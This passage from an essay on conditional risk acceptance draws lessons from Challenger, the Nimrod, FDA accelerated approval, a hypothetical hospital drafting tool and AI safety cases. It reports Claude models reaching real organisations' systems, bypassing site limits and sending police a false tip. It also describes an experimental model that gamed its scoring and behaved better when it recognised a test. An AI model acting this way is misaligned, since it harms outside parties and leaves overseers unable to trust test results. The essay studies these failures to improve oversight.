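Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability by having them search a target machine for hidden data inside a supposedly sealed computer environment. The models run without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, because those would interfere with the measurement. Safety therefore depended on the environments being offline. Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular, left some environments connected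 to the internet. Claude models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic started looking for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident in one of its own evaluations. It searched about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in six runs. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office asked whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the isolation had failed about six months before anyone at Anthropic knew.

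In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, setting up the test environments correctly. It monitored its employees' use of AI agents, but for evaluations it had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. With six bad runs in 141,006, a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one.

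Looking for the lapse itself is much easier. Before each exercise, someone can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and cancel the exercise if the connection succeeds. This takes seconds and doesn't depend on a model misusing the connection. It would have caught the error in January, before the earliest known incident. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation. Two companies can easily misunderstand each other and each rely on the other to run the test, so it is safest for the organisation that relies on the isolation to run it, even if its partner already has.

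The instructions for the exercises made matters worse by stating that Claude had no internet access, which was only an assumption. Anthropic thinks this false statement may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead, because that instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

thezvi draws a wider conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case for the safety of its models is that its monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, yet it found these incidents only because another company's disclosure made it look. The objection is fair, although it applies less to employees' everyday use of Claude, which Anthropic monitored more closely than its evaluations.

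### A test that no longer measures anything

Developers often justify a release by showing that the model lacks some dangerous ability. Suppose they agree that any model able to do AI research on its own would score at least 80% on a certain set of tasks. If the model scores 40%, they have evidence that it lacks the ability. If it scores 95%, the test is *saturated*. The model may still be unable to do the research, because real projects require things that the tasks leave out, but the developers can no longer use the test to check the condition "the model cannot do AI research on its own."

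By February 2026, many of Anthropic's tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to be useful. gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic describes the model's test results. The model had saturated most of the automated evaluations, so they "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out a level of autonomy that Anthropic treats as a threshold for stronger safeguards. It scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In August, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at "low" but was less confident in it than before, and ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated.

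Anthropic disclosed the loss in the system card, so anyone who read it could see that the condition had lapsed. The lapse could still go unnoticed further down the supply chain. A vendor that builds a product on a model may copy "passed the developer's autonomy evaluations" into its own paperwork and still have that claim there two models later.

The remedy is to replace a test before it saturates. Anthropic built a replacement called CoBench from research problems its staff had already solved, and left out those that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reliably solve. thezvi reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased internal model 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Two more gains of the same size would take the score to 87.8%, so CoBench may soon saturate too. A developer could commit to start building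 a harder test once a model scores, say, 60%. If scores kept rising by 12.5 points per model, it would have one or two more models in which to finish. Plotting the scores of successive Claude models would probably have given similar warning before Opus 4.6.

Saturation shows up in a test's scores, but a test can also become worthless while its scores still look good, if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. In the limitations of its August report, Anthropic concedes that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

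One of Anthropic's experiments gives an idea of how large the effect could be. According to thezvi, researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, then gave it programming tasks designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated significantly less when they presented the exercise as a test for cheating, and it often reasoned that the evaluation called for honest behaviour. Before this training, the model cheated about equally often either way. A developer that used only the openly labelled test would have underestimated how much the trained model cheats. Since the researchers created this model on purpose, the experiment doesn't establish how often ordinary models do the same.

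A useful check is to run the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the results. If the gap widens from one model to the next, the developer should stop treating good behaviour in tests that carry such signs as evidence. The comparison can detect only the effect of signs that the researchers know about and can remove, and a capable model may notice others. Other ways of overseeing models have generally become less dependable as well.

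### An exception that becomes routine

NASA's space shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters built in segments, and rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. After flights, engineers repeatedly found heat damage to the rings. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the main ring in one booster's nozzle joint and damaged the backup. That July the manager of the booster project imposed a *launch constraint*, meaning the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. On the next flight, on 28 January 1986, a different joint, also sealed by a pair of O-rings, failed, and *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven on board.

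The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) found that the senior officials who approved the launch did not know about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Days before the accident, staff had marked the O-ring problem as closed in a tracking system, though nobody had fixed it.

Each waiver had a rationale. The damage had stayed within what engineers thought the joint could tolerate, and the shuttle had come back safely. With each safe return the rationale seemed stronger, but the evidence hardly improved. After 24 flights without a disaster, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one was

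$$1 - 0.05^{1/24} = 0.12$$

or about 1 in 8 per flight. For the six waived flights taken alone, the limit was 39%. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

The flight records were better evidence of the risk than the shuttle's safe returns. The commission found heat damage on all four flights whose joints had been at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and the commission estimated that the failed joint was at about 28°F. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the evening before, but their managers overruled them. If the waivers had covered only temperatures at which the shuttle had already flown, the engineers would not have had to persuade their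 managers the night before the launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA's managers mostly followed the rules. Engineers found an anomaly, analysed it, judged it acceptable and recorded the judgement, and after several rounds of this they came to expect the damage. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". On this account, enforcing the waiver procedure more strictly would have achieved little, because people were already complying with it.

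Counting waivers would have been more useful. If NASA had let a project manager waive a constraint only twice in a row and required an official outside the project to sign any further waiver, that official would have had to decide on the third waived flight, which took off on 3 October 1985, almost four months before the accident. The official might still have approved the launch, because an escalation rule moves the decision to someone who may be under the same pressure to fly. Engineers had briefed NASA headquarters on the O-ring damage in August 1985, and the launches continued, although the commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that it should have led to repairs before the next flight.

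The chief medical officer could face this problem with the weekly limit on how fast nurses approve drafts. She can reasonably excuse a clinic for one week during a flu outbreak, but if she has excused it for six weeks, she has changed the condition and should either accept the higher risk in a new record or take drafting away from that clinic.

### A safety document that nobody reads

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the British government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had most likely ignited on a hot-air duct. The aircraft's design had exposed crews to this danger for decades.

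BAE Systems had compiled a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005, on behalf of the Ministry of Defence, to find dangers like this one. The safety case listed a fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft, but the engineers had not assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", yet had given the ministry the impression in 2004 that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the safety case without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's project team had not read them carefully. Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

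The Nimrod's more than 30 years of service help to explain the lack of interest. The people involved generally assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, so the safety case became a matter of paperwork. People relied on its statement that somebody had examined the hazards and dealt with them, which had never been true. This differs from the *Challenger* waivers, where conditions that had once been true stopped being true.

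Very little reading would have been enough to discover this. If 40% of the hazards were open, the chance that five entries picked at random would all be closed was

$$0.6^5 = 0.08$$

In 2004, two years before the accident, an official who opened the document at five random places would have had a 92% chance of finding unfinished work. A rule against accepting a safety case with an unclassified hazard would also have worked, but such a rule gives people a reason to declare every hazard tolerable. The official would still need to pick a few closed hazards and ask to see the evidence for closing them.

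Haddon-Cave thought length was part of the problem. He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct and easy to understand. That advice is hard to follow for a frontier AI model, and Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long. Still, thezvi and other outsiders went through it within weeks and disputed its arguments one by one, which is closer scrutiny than the Nimrod's safety case got from the people responsible for the aircraft. Publication helped, because only the official readers of a restricted document can check it, and they may not read it.

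A one-page acceptance record already helps the hospital. Before renewing the acceptance, the chief medical officer could also ask each owner to explain from memory what would make their condition fail. An owner who can't answer probably hasn't looked at the record since the last signature.

### Evidence that never arrives

Some acceptances depend on evidence that someone has promised to produce later. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then run a *confirmatory trial* to find out whether patients live longer or feel better. Until the results are in, doctors prescribe the drug based on a reasonable guess that it helps.

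The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022) that 104 of the FDA's 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, two public insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

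The figures show that the FDA's original deadlines often passed without ending the approval. The 35 overdue cases are a third of the unfinished cases and an eighth of all accelerated approvals, though the second fraction sounds much less alarming. Neither fraction shows how many of the drugs don't work, and a late trial may well confirm the benefit.

Approval makes the confirmatory trial harder to finish. Once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have little reason to join a study in which they might receive a placebo or an older treatment. The company has little reason to hurry either, since a negative result could force it to withdraw a product that is already selling. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020 and did so in April 2023.

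The regulator knew about the missed deadlines, so the lapses went unnoticed mainly by patients. A person filling a prescription would not have known that the trial was four years late. Checking this condition requires no statistics, and a simple comparison of dates would have revealed each lapse the day after the trial was due. Deciding how to respond is harder. If approval ended automatically, patients with few other options could lose an effective drug because its manufacturer was slow. A milder rule might stop new prescriptions and let existing patients continue, though it would still deny the drug to people who fell ill later.

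In December 2022, three months after the inspector general's report, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must also report on their progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Requiring an early start is probably the most valuable change, because companies can enrol patients while the trial is still the main way to get the drug. But the FDA doesn't have to impose this requirement, and it can't help with trials that were already years late. Many of these trials take several years, so the number overdue would fall slowly even if the reform worked as Congress intended.

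A hospital that accepts a tool now and promises to measure the nurses' miss rate later is in the same position the FDA was in before 2022. Once the nurses depend on the tool, switching it off becomes harder and measuring the miss rate becomes less urgent. The chief medical officer would do better to have the planted drafts ready before the first clinic starts.

### Lapses that nobody has found

Somebody eventually discovered every lapse described here, often because of an accident or another company's misfortune. An unknown number of undiscovered lapses are missing, so the cases can show how conditions fail, but not how often they fail or which mechanism is most common. They also can't show how long a lapse typically lasts, since the longest may still be going on. Anthropic supplies half the cases, but this doesn't show that it is unusually careless, because a company that publishes its failures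 will look worse than one that doesn't look for them.

Two separate searches can give a rough idea of what both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count fish. If one search finds *n*₁ incidents, another finds *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

After discovering its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search had found three of them, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which suggests that none remain undiscovered. But the formula assumes that the two searches miss incidents independently, and both relied on AI to read the transcripts. If a certain kind of incident looks harmless to an AI reader, both searches would miss it and the estimate would still be four. Even if the searches were independent, the estimate would be weak evidence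 because the numbers are so small.

An organisation can learn more about how well it detects lapses by causing some on purpose. The hospital could attach the wrong version identifier to a batch of test drafts, or disconnect the log of opened messages in a training clinic with no real patients, and time how long the responsible person takes to react. Unlike the planted drafts, which test whether nurses and reviewers notice errors, these drills test whether the organisation notices that a safeguard has lapsed. They can include only failures that somebody has thought of, and in February 2026 Anthropic's risk assessment did not even include its contractor platforms. The organisation also needs to run a fair number of drills, because if staff caught all ten lapses in a first round, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

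## What to do when a condition fails or an acceptance expires

A drill ends when the responsible person notices the wrong identifier. In a real lapse, that person still has most of the work ahead, usually with incomplete information and colleagues who want the tool back. The steps, in order, are:

1. Confirm that the condition has failed.
2. Put the system into the safe state chosen beforehand.
3. Estimate how many people the lapse has exposed since the last good check.
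4. Notify anyone the lapse may have harmed and anyone who can limit the harm.
5. Repair the fault, or add a temporary safeguard.
6. Decide afresh whether to accept the risk.

### From the alarm to the new decision

Checking that a failure is real prevents needless shutdowns, but it can also be used to put off necessary ones, so it needs a time limit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that pages the company's safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The limit should be shorter for more dangerous failures, as it is with the completion times for reactors.

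The hospital can stop the drafting first and investigate afterwards, because a pause adds little work. If drafting saves a nurse about a minute per message, an hour without it adds about 55 minutes of nurses' time across the whole network. The portal should also hide any drafts still waiting for a nurse, because the faulty model may have written those too.

The exposure estimate starts from the last time a check capable of catching this failure found nothing wrong. The search can be very large. Anthropic went through 481 million transcripts looking for unauthorised access. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built the evaluations in all four cases Anthropic identified, which helps to show where the isolation needs most attention.

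Notification can be very late even if the organisation acts soon after discovering the problem. *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a Claude model sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder on 18 July 2026, and that the tip went to a spam folder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, so at most 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notification.

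Requiring Anthropic to tell outsiders within a day of discovery would have saved 18 days at most. A daily review of every form its models submitted could have saved more than two months. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted any detectives, but Anthropic could not have counted on a spam filter to stop it. Whatever the law requires, the hospital needs deadlines for both detecting and reporting a lapse.

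A fix protects a system only once it is running there. While testing its own defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the root cause since February, before anyone knew the flaw was a security problem, but Brotli's developers had not released a new version.

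Someone independent should also retest the repair. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

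After some failures, the original acceptance is still valid. If identifiers go missing for an hour because of a network fault, drafting can resume once they return, if the record allows it. But if the lapse shows that the risk estimate or one of the checks was wrong, the chief medical officer accepted a different risk from the one her patients faced. She then has to sign a new record or leave drafting off.

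### Automatic and discretionary responses

Anthropic now responds automatically to some failures in its tests. A classifier detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The software then blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending one test task does little harm, so Anthropic can tolerate many false alarms.

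False alarms do more harm when they interrupt something useful. The hospital's first condition would shut drafting off unnecessarily in about 8% of quarters. If each shutdown lasted two of the quarter's 13 weeks, the hospital would lose 0.08 × 2/13, or about 1.2%, of the time the tool saves. That loss is small, but staff will remember the interruptions and may ask for a looser limit. Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

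A discretionary response lets someone consider things that the software cannot detect, such as a flu outbreak that makes late replies unusually dangerous. But it is slower, and everyone who wants the system to keep running may pressure the person deciding. A promise to use discretion is most believable when that person isn't responsible for the project's success and has stopped something before.

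OpenAI's 30-minute rule combines the two. People judge the alarm, but if they can't reach a conclusion in time, the activity is supposed to stop. The rule still depends on someone stopping the activity, and software that paused the run when time ran out would be more dependable. For the hospital, it is probably best to switch drafting off automatically and let only a person switch it back on.

### Full and partial shutdown

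The table compares the hospital's options if the model starts writing more dangerous drafts. It uses the earlier assumption that medication questions make up a tenth of the messages and produce half of the dangerous drafts.

| Response | Effect on dangerous messages | Cost | Believable if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Leaves only the nurses' own mistakes | All the time saved, about 22 nurse-hours a day | Enough nurses are available to write every reply |
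| Fewer functions: no drafts on medication questions | Halves them | About a tenth of the time saved | The portal can recognise medication questions |
| Fewer users: drafting in half the clinics | Halves them, but not for patients at the remaining clinics | Half the time saved | The fault affects only the clinics that lose drafting |
| Earlier model version | Returns them to the accepted level | Any improvements since then | The vendor still runs that version and the hospital can verify it |
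| Second nurse reads every draft | Cuts them by 60% to 90%, depending on what the second nurse misses | About 22 nurse-hours a day | The second nurse has time to read properly |

Partial responses are easier to carry out because fewer people lose something, but they work best when someone understands the fault. If the hospital doesn't know why the drafts have become dangerous, it can't assume that half of the danger still comes from medication questions, so it should shut drafting down completely and restore it in stages.

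OpenAI took this approach after an incident in July 2026 involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It immediately paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then examined each workload separately, giving safety and alignment work priority for the new environments. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. A month later, a significant number of workloads had not yet met the new standard.

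### The pauses of 2026 and their exit conditions

A pause also needs an *exit condition*, a statement of what must be true before the activity resumes. If the condition isn't measurable, the organisation can restart when the pause becomes inconvenient, and outsiders can't tell whether the danger has passed.

In August 2026, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The company first wanted "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model behaves as people intend. It didn't specify how much evidence it needed or what kind, so the condition for starting the run was not measurable.

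In September, a configuration error gave one of OpenAI's research models limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The company fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

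Reuters reports these steps but doesn't mention any measurable standard, such as a number of failed escape attempts, that OpenAI had committed to meeting before it restarted. Three days before the restart, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An outsider could check whether such a document exists, but OpenAI was still working on the framework, and the document's existence wouldn't show that the isolation works.

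Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). It is unclear whether Anthropic has published a measurable condition for restoring that access.

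On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. As stated, the exit condition has no measurable threshold, so filters that block 91% of dangerous requests instead of 90% would meet it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Anthropic's voluntary actions first steps that the company hopes to formalise, so a threshold may follow.

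Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did better. After its AI agents acted against real people during a test, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and named three changes it would make before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations and their environments. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluations. Outsiders could compare the promise with the result. But the conditions were tasks to complete, so the institute could meet them with controls that were tighter than before but still too loose.

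To end its release pause, Anthropic could require the filters to block all of 600 dangerous requests written by people who have never seen how the filters work. By the rule of three, that would put the miss rate for requests of that kind below about 1 in 200. If the threshold were published, attackers would learn roughly how often they could expect to succeed, and engineers might tune the filters to the test. A developer worried about this could give the threshold to an outside evaluator before testing begins and publish it after the restart.

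### Would anyone switch off a system people depend on?

An obvious objection to conditional acceptance is that nobody will shut a system down once people rely on it, and these pauses don't show otherwise. OpenAI stopped training and research runs, the AI Security Institute stopped tests, and Anthropic restricted its own evaluations and held back models that the public didn't have yet. All of this was disruptive, but none of it took a working service away from customers.

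Millstone is better evidence, because its operators shut down a working power reactor during a heatwave. But their licence specified exactly when they had to do it, and other power stations could help cover the shortfall. Few organisations that use AI have prepared either a rule that exact or a substitute that good.

A hospital can lose its substitute for the model through ordinary staffing decisions. The model's drafting saves about 22 nurse-hours a day, the work of nearly three nurses. If three nurses leave and the hospital doesn't replace them, shutting the model off for a week would leave about 150 hours of message work undone. Late replies might then hurt more patients than the model would, and the chief medical officer could be right to leave it on.

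She can prevent this by adding a condition that the hospital always has enough nurses available to answer messages unaided for two weeks. She can also switch drafting off in each clinic for one unannounced day a month, which loses about 3% of the time saved and shows whether the nurses can still cope. The spare staff are much more expensive, and a hospital that bought the tool to reduce its wage bill may not want to pay for them.

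In that case she should leave the shutdown out of her risk estimate. Suppose the share of dangerous drafts rose to 1 in 200 and drafting stayed on. With nurses missing 1 in 10, 240 dangerous messages a year would reach patients. If she wouldn't accept 240, she shouldn't use the shutdown to justify accepting the tool.

The objection is strongest for systems that cannot safely be turned off, such as one that routes emergency calls. For those, the organisation needs a simpler system or an earlier version ready to take over, and it has to test switching to it regularly.

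### Seven weeks on the wrong model

On Monday 22 March 2027, ten weeks after the chief medical officer signed the acceptance record, a support engineer at the vendor mentions that the hospital has been using a compressed copy of the model since 1 February. The vendor had not announced the change. The identifier on each draft had stayed the same, so the version check had passed every time. The head of IT asks for written confirmation but, as the record requires when the model changes, switches drafting off without waiting for it.

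The matching identifiers don't count as good checks, because they could not have revealed this change. The last good check was the hospital's own test before the signature on 12 January, so the first exposure estimate has to cover 69 days and about 91,000 drafts. The vendor's logs then confirm the date of the change. The portal's records support it, because nurses began editing the drafts more heavily in the first week of February. That narrows the exposure to

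$$480{,}000 \times \frac{49}{365} \approx 64{,}400 \text{ drafts}$$

Ten physicians spend five hours each reading a random sample of 3,000 of these drafts and find six that are dangerous, or 1 in 500. The best estimate is therefore 129 dangerous drafts over the seven weeks, with a 95% range of about 47 to 280. About 13 dangerous messages reached patients if nurses missed 10% of them, and about 52 if nurses missed 40%. At the rate the chief medical officer thought most likely when she signed, fewer than one would have reached patients.

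If 1 in 50 such messages kills or permanently disables someone, as supposed earlier, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the 13 has done so, so the hospital has to find the patients as well as count them. Reading all 64,400 sent messages would take more than 1,000 hours. The physicians start with the 6,400 or so about medication, which take about 107 hours and should include half of the dangerous ones if the share supposed earlier still holds. They call each affected patient as soon as they find an error, then search the other messages for symptoms that need urgent care. The chief medical officer tells the nurses on the first day, since a patient may call about a message before anyone has reviewed it.

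She now has to choose whether to keep drafting switched off or bring it back with a second nurse reading every draft. At 1 in 500, the model would write 80 dangerous drafts a month, and the first nurse would miss eight. If the second nurse missed 1 in 10 of those, roughly one a month would reach a patient. But the second nurse is more likely to miss errors that the first nurse also missed. If the second nurse missed 4 in 10, about three a month would reach patients. Nurses writing every reply unaided would send fewer than one dangerous reply a month, even on the less favourable of the two earlier assumptions (eight a year).

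The second reading would also take about a minute per draft, which is all the time the tool saves. Extra review would therefore lose about as much time as suspending drafting and probably protect patients less, so she keeps drafting off. She might choose differently if the tool saved three minutes per draft, or if patients were already waiting days for an answer.

The vendor restores the original model on Thursday. The hospital runs it on 3,000 stored messages, and physicians find no dangerous replies. On 5 April, the chief medical officer signs a new record, because the old one relied on an identifier that doesn't reliably identify the model. The vendor has agreed to let the hospital see the model's token probabilities, so a script can test every hour whether the model has changed. During the two weeks without drafting, nurses have worked about 300 extra hours, and physicians have spent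 more than 200 hours reading.

### Renewing an acceptance honestly

The new record expires on 5 October 2027. The chief medical officer should start the review six weeks earlier, on 24 August, to leave time to read a full sample. She should renew only if she would be willing to introduce the tool that day on the evidence she has. That evidence has to come from the months since her last signature and from the model now in use, because the 3,000 clean replies from March can't show how nurses behave in September. It should also include the nurses' miss rate if the hospital has begun to measure it with planted drafts.

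If every condition has held and the evidence is new, she can renew the acceptance herself. Sending the board every routine renewal would mostly train its members to sign without reading. But a renewal that carries over a failed condition or an overdue repair is in effect a waiver. Before the *Challenger* accident, one manager was able to waive the same launch constraint six times in a row.

The hospital could allow two such renewals of up to three months each. The chief executive would have to sign the first and the board the second. If the repair still isn't finished when the second renewal ends, the hospital would have to turn drafting off.

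A higher approver usually knows less about the drafts and may trust whoever recommends the renewal. The application should list what the hospital promised at the last signature and what it has done since, and the patient safety officer should add the best case for refusing. Even then, the board will probably approve most renewals. The rule may do more good before the meeting, because a director who would have to explain the same unfinished repair to the board has a strong reason to finish it.

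Drafting should stop at the deadline and resume when the results arrive, because an extension that requires no evidence can easily lead to another. Short extensions are harder to refuse. If the physicians' sample is two weeks late in October, an extension might let through only about two more dangerous messages, even at the highest rate consistent with the record, assuming nurses miss 1 in 10. Stopping drafting would take up about 300 nurse-hours, even though only the paperwork is late.

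## How safety cases for frontier AI state the conditions they rest on

The hospital's acceptance record is short because the drafting tool does one job for one organisation. The developer of a general-purpose model has to justify releasing it to millions of users, many of whom will use it in ways nobody listed beforehand. A safety case for such a model also rests on conditions, but they are scattered through a long argument, and few have an owner or a deadline.

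### Where the conditions are

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The *objectives* define "safe enough", the *arguments* explain why the model meets that definition, and the *evidence* supports the arguments. The *scope* sets the conditions under which the case holds. It specifies the model, its safeguards, who has access, which changes would require an updated case, and any time limits, assumptions or excluded uses. For example, a developer might limit the case to two years, or assume that a safeguard withstands *jailbreaks*, prompts that users write to get around it.

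Medical diagnosis is one of their examples of a use that a developer might exclude. If the hospital's vendor had built its tool on a model with that exclusion, the developer's safety case might not cover a draft that tells a patient what a rash could be. The chief medical officer would need to ask about any such exclusion before relying on the safety case.

Objectives, arguments and evidence also contain conditions, which are easier to miss. A common objective for self-driving cars is to be at least as safe as a human driver. If human drivers became safer, perhaps because more cars braked automatically, a self-driving car could stop meeting the objective without any change to its software.

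The argument in a safety case may rely on the capability thresholds in the developer's safety framework. Buhl and colleagues think the developer then has to show that the model stays below those thresholds and explain why a model below them is safe enough to release. That explanation is a *load-bearing claim*, one whose failure would undermine the conclusion. If criminals found a way to do serious harm with a weaker model, the claim would be false even if the model's test scores hadn't changed. The evaluation report used as evidence describes what the model could do with the prompts and tools available on the day of the test.

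A safety case's objective may be impossible to check directly in operation. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets an annual threshold of one in ten million for events that kill a thousand people or more. By the rule of three, supporting that threshold directly would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. After release, the developer can only check the claims that support the objective.

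### A year of better prompts and a tenth more training

The sketch describes an imaginary model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free online account can use. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe and supports this by testing it against *capability red lines*, levels of dangerous ability that the model must not reach.

Release-day tests can't settle this permanently, because users find better prompts and build better tools around a model, and the developer may train it further. The sketch therefore combines the earlier allowance for a year of better prompts and tools with an allowance for further training. The second allowance is measured against the computation used for *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. Once the model goes beyond these allowances, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

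The training allowance is easier to check. Pre-training took 10²⁶ operations, so 10% of that is 10²⁵, and a script could keep a running total of all later training. But Buhl and colleagues write "over 10%", which sets no upper limit. They may mean that the tests allowed for at least that much later training. In that case 10% is the safe figure to enforce, but a signed document would have to make this clear.

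Computation is also an imperfect measure of what the model has learned. If better methods made training three times as efficient, the model could improve by the full amount allowed when the script had counted only a third of the permitted operations.

The prompting allowance is harder to check because "one year of expected capability improvements" is ambiguous. It could mean that the case expires after twelve months, which is easy to check, or it could mean the amount of improvement the developer expected in a year, which users might reach much sooner.

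Suppose the model scores 30% on a test of some dangerous ability, and the red line is 50%. The developer expects a year of better prompting to add 10 points and the extra training to add 5, for a total of 45%. Users then improve their prompts twice as fast as expected, and the developer completes the extra training in the first six months. If the effects simply add up, the scores are:

| Months after release | Gain from prompting | Gain from training | Score |
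|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 15 | 5 | 50% |
| 12 | 20 | 5 | 55% |

The model has used up both allowances after six months and reaches the red line after nine. A developer that repeated the test every quarter would discover the problem at six months and have three months to respond. If it waited a year to retest, it would find out three months after the model had reached the red line.

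That works only if the test is precise enough. With 100 tasks, a score of 45% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the model might already be over the red line. With 400 tasks, the margin is about 5 points, which is just enough. The testers must also use the best prompts and tools anyone has found. The developer can study what its customers do, but a criminal who discovers a better method has good reason to keep it secret.

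The sketch leaves out most of what makes a condition checkable: who repeats the test, how often, and what to presume if nobody does. The required action has no deadline either, and it is unclear whether the model stays available while the developer prepares the new case. Buhl and colleagues meant only to illustrate the idea, and they don't claim that a case like this would be sufficient. A developer that used it for a real decision could add something like this:

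- Every three months, a team outside the product group runs 400 tasks with the best prompts and tools it can find.
- If the score reaches 45%, or the result is two weeks late, the developer stops admitting new users that day.
- The head of safety then has 30 days to get a new case approved. If that fails, the developer withdraws the model.

### What each kind of argument needs to stay true

Buhl and colleagues take four kinds of argument from earlier work by Clymer and others. An *inability* argument is that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm. A *control* argument is that the safeguards would prevent the harm. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model won't try to cause it. In a *deference* argument, the developer relies on other AI systems to verify that the model is safe, so the same questions apply to those systems.

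| Argument | What has to stay true | What the developer can measure after release | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Tests bring out the model's full ability, and the red lines are in the right places | Scores with newer prompts and tools | Whether a model below the red lines could do harm in a way nobody has considered |
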